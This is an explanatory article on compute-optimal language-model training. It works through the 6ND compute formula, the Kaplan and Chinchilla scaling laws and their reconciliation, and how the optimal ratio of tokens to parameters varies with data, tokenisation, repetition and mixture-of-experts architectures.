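# Compute-optimal training of language models, and how the optimum changes when training data must be repeated

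## What has to be divided when a model is trained on a fixed compute budget?

Compute-optimal training means choosing the size of a language model and the amount of text to train it on so that a fixed amount of computation produces the best predictions. A larger model and a longer training run both use more computation, so with a fixed budget, increasing one means reducing the other. Developers often know their budget in advance because they know how many chips they will have and for how long. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, note that a developer can typically train a very large model only once, so the split has to be right before the run begins.

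### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. They start at random values, and training changes them to improve the predictions. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

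At each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of text and compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that came next. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the full-sized model used batches of 3.2 million tokens and processed 300 billion tokens in all, which takes roughly 94,000 steps. The total number of tokens processed, D, is the other quantity in the trade-off.

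Developers judge a trained model by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. They measure it on held-out text, which they keep out of training, because a model can lower its loss on the training text just by memorising it.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports how loss fell during the training of Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Loss on the 2% of the data held out from training was 3.15 after the first billion training tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 at the end of the run, after 270 billion. This means the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token rose from about 1 in 23 to 1 in 10, and then to a little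 better than 1 in 6.5. The first drop in loss took 11 billion tokens, and the second, smaller drop took 258 billion.

An epoch is one pass over a developer's distinct text. A run of R epochs over U unique tokens processes D = R × U tokens, so D equals U when there is one epoch.

### Why a run costs about 6ND

The compute needed for training follows from the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, it performs two operations, multiplying the parameter by an incoming number and adding the product to a running sum.

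The backward pass works out the corrections using two calculations. The first gives the effect of each parameter on the loss, which is the correction itself. The second gives the effect of each intermediate value on the loss, which is used to find the corrections for earlier layers. Each calculation takes as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations to the forward pass's two.

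JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to the arithmetic of these models, derives the same total from matrix multiplication. A matrix with P rows and M columns holds P × M parameters. Running T tokens through it takes 2TPM operations forward and 2TPM for each of the two derivatives, which makes 6TPM. Summed over all the matrices in a model and all the tokens in a run, the compute is

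C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3 this comes to 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the total that its developers give.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones in its context. This part depends on the length of the context as well as the number of parameters. GPT-3's developers put it at typically less than 10% of the total for the models they analysed. Hoffmann and colleagues itemised the computation for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An error of that size hardly matters when choosing between splits that differ by factors of two or ten.

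A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them per token.

### One budget, many splits

Once C is fixed, the product N × D is fixed too, and doubling the model halves the text. Take a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, small by current standards. Each of these runs uses all of it:

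| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter (D/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 billion | 400 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 |
| 2 billion | 50 billion | 25 |
| 4 billion | 25 billion | 6.25 |

Each time N doubles, D halves, so the ratio of tokens to parameters in the last column falls by a factor of four. Published ratios can therefore differ widely between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

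A very small model has too few parameters to represent the patterns in language, however long it is trained. A very large one uses up the compute budget before it has processed enough text to set its parameters well. The lowest held-out loss lies somewhere in between, and finding it takes experiments because 6ND doesn't predict loss.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers can't run those experiments at full size, because each would take as much compute as training the final model. Instead, they train many small models, fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses, and extend it to their planned budget.

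Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on data sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful and training ran nearly until the loss stopped falling, the loss depended on model size as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law: each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here about 0.95. The equivalent curve for compute, with the budget well divided, has an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The gains are dependable but small. On the first formula, halving the loss through model size alone would take some 9,000 times as many parameters.

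In an early test, GPT-3's developers extended the compute trend two orders of magnitude beyond the runs it was fitted to and found at most a slight departure from it. But the curves are empirical fits, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of them. They expected the trends to level off at some point, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. They also warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

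Forecasters of AI progress use scaling laws for much the same reason as developers. Forecasters can project spending and chip performance, and a scaling law converts the resulting compute into an expected level of model performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses scaling laws in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* to bound the compute needed to train a transformative model. It combines that bound with assumptions about investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone might train one. The division of the budget matters to forecasters too, because it determines how much text a given amount of compute will require. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, covers both data availability and hardware constraints.

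### The answer before 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to work out how a developer should divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. For ten times the compute, Hoffmann and colleagues later rounded this to a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data.

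Kaplan and colleagues observed that larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. It was therefore more compute-efficient to train a large model and stop early, at a loss about 10% above the level it would eventually have reached. The more usual practice was to train a smaller model to within about 2% of its own eventual loss. They estimated that the early-stopped model would have 2.7 times as many parameters and reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

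They also found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needed at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Small errors in dividing compute between model size and training data therefore waste little of it. An error in the exponent that relates optimal model size to compute is more serious, because the resulting error in model size grows with the budget.

OpenAI soon followed this advice with GPT-3, whose paper cites the analysis as the reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. The paper compares RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters that processed 2 trillion tokens, with a version of GPT-3 that was almost ten times larger and processed 300 billion tokens using about the same compute.

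Other developers kept close to that token count while their models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues list the largest models of the period (the ratios follow from their figures):

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
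| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

MT-NLG's training put even more of the compute into model size than Kaplan advised. By the 6ND count, it used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Kaplan's exponent of 0.27 for tokens against compute would have implied about 30% more tokens than GPT-3, but MT-NLG was trained on 10% fewer.

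The 2020 paper itself contained a warning that two of its curves would eventually contradict each other. The amount of text it recommended grew so slowly with compute that the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that much text could support. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the curves would cross at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, within about a factor of ten either way, and thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, training MT-NLG took about that much compute.

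In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion, and attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's result partly to how the earlier runs set their learning rates. A hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as many tokens under equal growth, compared with about 3.5 times as many under Kaplan's exponent.

### When the text is too short for the run

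Newer models have been trained on far more than the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 processed. *ÜberWeb* lists 9 to 15 trillion tokens for several of Meta's Llama models and 36 trillion, or 120 times GPT-3's total, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

Raw web pages are plentiful, but much of their content is of little use for training. When Smith and colleagues prepared two snapshots of the web for MT-NLG, only about a quarter of the documents were in English and had any body text. Their quality filter then removed around 80% of the remaining text. The shortage is worse in narrower fields. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write that the available data sets for mathematics, code and languages with few written resources are often orders of magnitude smaller than what a developer has the compute to train on.

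Mild repetition was already common. GPT-3's training run went over Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of its filtered web text, and MT-NLG's run had a similar pattern. GPT-3's developers had enough web text to avoid any repeats, but they chose to repeat the better sources and accept a little overfitting, which means that the model fits its training text more closely than new text.

A developer who runs out of unique text has to decide how often to repeat it as well as how large to make the model. With both the budget and the text fixed, each choice constrains the other. Suppose that the budget is again 6 × 10²⁰ operations but only 25 billion unique tokens exist. A model of 4 billion parameters uses up the budget in one epoch. A model of 2 billion can make two passes over the text, one of 1 billion can make four, and one of half a billion can make eight. A repeated token takes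 as many operations as a new one, because D in 6ND counts every token the model processes, including repeats, but its benefit may well be smaller.

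## How did Hoffmann et al. find the best split between parameters and tokens?

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best split by training over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They had more text available than any single run would use. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, put the lower end at 44 million parameters, the size of the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues listed. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

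The results depend on how Hoffmann et al. set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run because smaller steps late in training reduce the loss further. Hoffmann et al. lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve that ended when the run did. When they planned the curve for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one, the final loss was clearly worse.

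Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run, whatever its length, and had used losses from partway through a run to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning rate is still high at that point, so a short run looks worse than it would with its own schedule. The distortion matters most at small budgets, where the best runs are short. It makes small models trained for longer look better than they should at those budgets, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

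### The lower envelope of the training curves

For the first method, Hoffmann et al. trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with learning-rate schedules that differed in length by up to a factor of 16. Each run produced a curve of loss against the compute used so far.

They smoothed these curves, filled in the gaps between measurements, and plotted them together. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. These points form the lower envelope of the curves. All the points came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had already fallen most of the way.

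The last step was to fit two power laws to the points:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b,

where N_opt and D_opt are the best number of parameters and tokens for compute C. Both exponents came out at 0.50.

The team made an early check at a training budget of 10²¹ operations, where Kaplan's analysis put the optimal size at 4.68 billion parameters and the envelope gave 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

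### Equal-compute curves

For the second method, the team fixed nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, including the 6 × 10²⁰ budget split four ways in the previous section's table. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget, and compared the final losses. This method gives fewer data points than the envelope, but each comes from a completed run.

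Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget form a valley. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Train models of different sizes at each budget, with 6ND held equal to C.
2. Fit a parabola to the loss as a function of log N, and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
3. Plot the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent a.

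The slope was 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other data sets, using four compute budgets for each. The slope for parameters was 0.50 on C4, a public corpus of web text, and 0.53 on code from GitHub, so the near-equal split also held on data other than DeepMind's own mixture of text.

This is probably the most widely used of the three methods, because it needs only simple curve fitting. Czech and colleagues list researchers at Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among those who have used it.

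### A formula for the loss

The envelope and the equal-compute curves locate the best split but give no general expression for the loss of a model away from it. For the third method, the team took the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted one formula to them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the average uncertainty about the next token that remains even for a perfect predictor.

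A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A model with N parameters can represent only some ways of predicting text, and even the best of these has a higher loss than the perfect predictor. A sets the scale of this extra loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.

B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. The model takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text, so it doesn't reach the best predictor its size allows. B and β play the same roles for data as A and α do for model size.

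The formula keeps the two shortfalls separate, so adding parameters doesn't change the data term and adding tokens doesn't change the size term. Theory gives some support for this form, though not for the exact values. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results suggesting an exponent of 1/2 for the size term in simple two-layer networks, and of at most 1/2 for the data term. Their fitted exponents were lower, at α = 0.34 for size and β = 0.28 for data. The other constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

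Hoffmann et al. chose the five constants that minimised the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Huber loss gives less weight to outliers than squared error does. Because this kind of search can stop at a local minimum, they started it from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result. Minimising the fitted formula for a given budget gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

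All three methods also predict the best model for the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ operations:

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best N at Gopher's budget | Best D at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Equal-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |
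| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | – |

The 2.4 trillion follows from 40 billion parameters and C = 6ND.

The small differences between the three fits lead to very different token counts for a model with a trillion parameters. The optimum is 21.2 trillion tokens according to the envelope, 26.5 trillion according to the equal-compute curves and 94.1 trillion according to the loss formula. The loss formula's estimate is so much higher partly because the formula was fitted incorrectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got results compatible with the other two methods.

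### Deriving the best split

The optimum is the N and D that minimize L(N, D) subject to 6ND = C. We can derive it from the form of the formula, whatever the constants are.

Once the developer has chosen N, the budget fixes the number of tokens at D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

At the lowest point of this curve, its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N gives

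−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Now multiply through by N, move the negative term to the other side, and write 1/D for 6N/C:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

This is the condition for the best split. Raising the number of parameters, N, by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of the left side, αA/N^α, and training on 1% more tokens lowers it by about 1% of the right side. Both changes require the same extra compute, so if the two sides differ, a developer could lower the loss by moving compute towards the larger one. As N grows within a fixed compute budget, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they are equal at exactly one split, which minimises the loss.

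To get N itself, put D = C/(6N) back into the condition and collect the powers of N:

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β.

Taking the root, and then using D = C/(6N) again, gives the two power laws:

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents add up to 1 because N × D always equals C/6. The exponent for model size has β, the data exponent, in its numerator. If β is large, extra tokens shrink the data term quickly, so as the budget grows, relatively few extra tokens are needed and more of the compute can go into parameters.

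Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

Compute enters this ratio only through the last factor. When α = β, the exponent on that factor is zero and the factor equals 1 at every budget. The ratio is then a constant, and G simplifies so that

D_opt/N_opt = (B/A)^(1/α).

The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays fixed only if the two shortfalls shrink at the same rate. With the third method's exponents, 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, the best ratio rises by about 20% for every tenfold increase in compute.

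Whether the exponents are equal also affects the accuracy of the parabolas in the equal-compute method. When α = β, a model twice the best size has the same loss as one half the best size, so the curve of loss against the logarithm of model size is symmetrical. A parabola fitted to this curve has its lowest point at the true optimum if the sampled sizes are centred there. When α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper, which shifts the parabola's lowest point away from the optimum.

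Czech and colleagues measured this error on noise-free artificial data generated from Hoffmann's published formula. The estimated best number of tokens was 0.3% too low when the sampled sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% too low when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. Errors of that size hardly matter, but the samples in this experiment were centred exactly on the optimum, which researchers don't know in advance. Czech and colleagues saw signs of off-centre sampling in the published curves of several well-known studies, including Hoffmann's. If the sampling drifts further off centre as budgets grow, the estimated exponent is also wrong.

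### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the formula's constants only for their own data set, MassiveText. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, needed constants for C4, so they fitted the formula to 54 of Hoffmann's data points from that corpus. The equal-compute curves on C4 had given exponents of exactly 0.50 and 0.50, so they required α and β to be equal. This means that their fit assumes a constant number of tokens per parameter and can't be evidence for one. The result was

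L(N, D) = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353.

Because the exponents are equal, the ratio comes first:

D/N = (1488/521)^(1/0.353) = 19.5 tokens per parameter.

For Gopher's budget, N × D = 5.76 × 10²³ / 6 = 9.6 × 10²². Since D is 19.5 times N,

N = √(9.6 × 10²² / 19.5) ≈ 70 billion parameters

D = 19.5 × N ≈ 1.37 trillion tokens.

The formula's result closely matches the optimum from Hoffmann et al.'s equal-compute curves on C4, which was 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. For the smaller budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the same ratio gives about 2.3 billion parameters and 44 billion tokens, close to the 2-billion-parameter row in the previous section's table.

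The formula also shows how much a poor split costs. Each of these runs uses Gopher's budget:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.5 trillion | 313 | 0.126 | 0.047 | 2.044 |
| 35 billion | 2.7 trillion | 78 | 0.099 | 0.061 | 2.029 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 2.025 |
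| 140 billion | 0.69 trillion | 4.9 | 0.061 | 0.099 | 2.029 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.2 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 2.044 |

For a fixed compute budget, loss changes very little near the best model size. A model twice or half that size has a loss only 0.005 higher, and a run with the best split could match it with about 15% less compute. At four times the best size, roughly where Gopher was, the loss is still only 0.019 higher. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a run with the best split could match it with about half the compute.

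### Chinchilla against Gopher

The predictions for Gopher's budget were extrapolated from much smaller runs. The largest budget in the equal-compute experiments was 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/190 of Gopher's. To test the extrapolation, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size was at the upper end of the 40 to 70 billion parameters that the three methods predicted. Gopher had four times as many parameters and processed 300 billion tokens.

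Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same compute. By the 6ND count, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³. A fuller count by Hoffmann et al. puts Gopher at 6.3 × 10²³.

Chinchilla did better on nearly everything the team measured:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
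| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four. Random guessing scores 25% on this benchmark, and GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Competitive forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4% for June 2023, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early.

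Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text tested from the Pile dataset. Hoffmann et al. measured this in bits per byte because the two models divide text into tokens slightly differently. On the Pile's web pages, for example, Chinchilla needed 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher 0.691. They put less weight on these results than on MMLU and BIG-bench because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

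The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the split. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the rule that turns each correction into a change in the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. On a model with 680 million parameters, the new setup gave a clearly lower loss than the old one, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from these changes. It's unclear how much, because nobody trained a 280-billion-parameter model with the new setup.

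Whatever the source of its gains, Chinchilla is more practical to use than Gopher. It has a quarter of the parameters, so running it takes about a quarter of the compute and memory.

Soon after Chinchilla, Google released PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 768 billion training tokens. It used around five times Chinchilla's compute and outperformed it on a range of tasks. This is consistent with Chinchilla's result, because a large enough budget can make up for a poor split. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, estimated that the best use of PaLM's budget would have been to train a 140-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens.

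Hoffmann et al. acknowledged that they had only two comparable large training runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none at intermediate sizes to test the prediction. They trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. Comparing the two models can show that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but not whether 70 billion parameters was better than 50 billion or 100 billion.

They also saw signs that a power law isn't quite the right shape. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the measured best model size curves slightly, growing more slowly at high budgets. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the envelope, the lines gave different predictions for large budgets. They left this curvature out of their main analysis and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size at high budgets. The curvature helps explain why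 the loss formula favoured smaller models than the other methods did, since the Huber loss gave the low-budget runs less weight.

Every run in the scaling analysis used less than one epoch of data, so the fitted constants describe only the value of new tokens.

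## How firm is the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter?

Under the rule, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grow in proportion as compute increases, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Several teams have confirmed the proportional growth, at least approximately. The figure of 20 is much less general. Published optimal ratios differ more than tenfold, depending on the data, the architecture and the training recipe.

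The ratio is harder to estimate because it is sensitive to the coefficients A and B in the loss formula. When α and β are equal, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α). Since α is about a third, the ratio varies roughly as the cube of B/A, and an estimate of B/A that is 10% too high makes the ratio about 30% too high. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents equal one third almost regardless of the details of the data, in which case the ratio would depend only on the coefficients.

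The loss also changes very little near the optimum. In the worked example for Gopher's budget, a fourfold error in the ratio added only 0.005 to the loss, so researchers need very precise measurements to find the lowest point.

### The faulty fit in the original paper

Hoffmann and colleagues' own results disagree about the ratio. At Gopher's budget, the printed constants for their loss formula give a much smaller model and twice as much text as the lower envelope does:

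| Estimate at Gopher's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Loss formula, printed constants | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Loss formula, unrounded constants | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Loss formula, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper. Each dot on the chart represented one training run. Its position showed the model size and compute, and its colour showed the loss. They converted the chart to a format that lists each dot's coordinates and colour, then used these to calculate the model size, compute and loss. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer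 than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

They found two faults. The first was that Hoffmann et al. rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens. The rounding accounts for the difference between 32 and 40 billion parameters in the table.

The second fault was that Hoffmann et al. averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made the loss values so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the minimum, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the model-size exponent was so narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

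Their refit was

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* refits the loss formula from Hoffmann's third method. In the refit, the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and the optimal ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. This agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. The formula's individual constants are much less certain than the exponent. For example, B, the coefficient of the data term, has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. Research on repeated data often starts from a formula of this kind, so errors in the constants carry over to it.

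Schaeffer and colleagues found another problem in the original paper, this time in the model sizes. Applying the standard formula to each model's published dimensions gave parameter counts 4% to 15% below the published ones. They refitted the loss with the published counts, the standard counts and counts from an adjusted formula. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter with all three. It fell slightly as compute grew, by 1.2 for each tenfold increase with the published counts and by 0.6 with the standard ones.

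They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, to see what would break the result:

- Multiplying every count by the same factor moved the ratio but left it constant across budgets.
- Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting made it fall. The largest change was about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model.
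- Stretching the differences in size between models made the ratio fall with compute, and compressing them made it rise.
- Random errors raised the estimated ratio and made it far less certain, but gave it no clear trend.

So the result holds even if the analysis contains fairly large mistakes. But these tests all reuse Hoffmann's training runs, so they can't show whether 20 is right for a different model or data set.

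### Why Kaplan's answer was different

Subtracting parameters from every model is close to what Kaplan and colleagues did when they left embedding parameters out of their counts. Embedding parameters hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Their share of a model's parameters is large in small models and becomes tiny as models grow.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested whether leaving out embedding parameters could explain the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. They rewrote Hoffmann's loss formula without these parameters and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range Kaplan had used. On these curves, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.78 using Besiroglu's constants and C^0.74 using Hoffmann's, compared with Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. They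 also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked from real runs on a larger scale. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one feature after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

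| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

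The last layer of a model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the period at the start of a training run when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens in Porian's reproduction. At small compute budgets, that was at least as long as the best run. To get through it, small models had to train on more tokens than they otherwise needed, which made the best number of tokens look high at small budgets and seem to grow slowly as the budget increased.

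The last correction was to tune the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. With Kaplan's large batches, the best small runs had only a few hundred steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedules, which didn't match the length of each run. Matching them lowered Porian's exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, switching from Kaplan's schedules to Hoffmann's slightly raised the exponent, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies it should fall. A well-matched schedule lowers the loss, but it seems to have little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens.

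Porian's compute budgets were far below Hoffmann's, and all these corrections matter less for large models. Still, extrapolating the final fit more than 20,000-fold, to Chinchilla's budget, gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. This is good evidence that model size and training data should grow in proportion, and it comes from a different team, code base and data set.

### Other data and other architectures

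The amount of text in a token depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters does too. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained 988 models with an architecture that let them set the average token length from 1 to 12 bytes, where a byte is one letter in plain English text. The best number of tokens per parameter changed with token length, but the best number of bytes per parameter stayed at about 60. The same pattern held in a further 320 models with ordinary tokenisers. For English text, 60 bytes is about 13 tokens with Llama 3's tokeniser, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and about 60 tokens with one token per character.

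The figure of 60 bytes is for English. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for both Russian and Hindi. The ratios differ partly because of how computers store these scripts. A Russian sentence, for example, takes about twice as many bytes as its English translation. When Limisiewicz and colleagues padded English text with dummy bytes to double its length, its best ratio rose from 62 to 91.

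The effect of data quality is less clear. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the best model size grew faster with compute on OpenWebText2, with an exponent of 0.578, than on their main data set. They attributed this to OpenWebText2's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated the text, since it has only about 30 billion tokens. If so, repetition caused at least part of the increase in DeepSeek's exponent.

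Architecture can move the ratio further. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a loss formula to more than 280 runs with different numbers of experts. Their optima, in tokens per active parameter, were:

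| Compute budget | One expert (ordinary model) | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 17 | 37 |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 12 | 20 |
| 10²² | 4.7 | 8.0 | 11 |

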